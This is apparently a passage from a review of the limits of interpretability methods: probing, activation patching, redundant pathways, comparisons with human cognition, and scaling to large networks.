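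### What inspection leaves open

Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Vegner and colleagues warn that a program trained to read a property from a network's activity can succeed even when the property has nothing to do with the task. They describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which the variables behind a task could be read from a transformer's activity, but the transformer did not use them on unfamiliar problems and failed. Berens and Bird similarly found an ordered code in people who could not use the ranking.

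Changing the activity is better evidence, but it also has limits. An inserted state may be unlike anything the network produces itself, so inserting it can show that the second step can use a middle item, but not that it normally does. Shi's reverse experiment helps with this because it removed a state the model had produced. Networks can also have more than one route to an answer. Liu and colleagues cite work in which models still answered some combined questions after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first fact.

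Finding the mechanism in a network does not show how people do the same task. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found similar patterns of common-sense reasoning in 46 language models and two groups of people, but the mechanisms behind those patterns could still differ. Inspecting a network can, however, show that a given mechanism can produce a given pattern of answers.

Methods that work on a small network may also fail on a large one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that their method is specific to modular addition, and that interpreting large networks will require strategies that work across tasks. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described his team's move to a more pragmatic approach to interpretability, the study of models' inner workings.

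Testing whether a model uses a middle item to reach its answer doesn't require a complete account of the model. Shi only had to find where the model represented the item and change that representation. But the result applies only to the questions Shi tested, and the same model may answer other kinds of question differently, as Khandelwal and Pavlick found.
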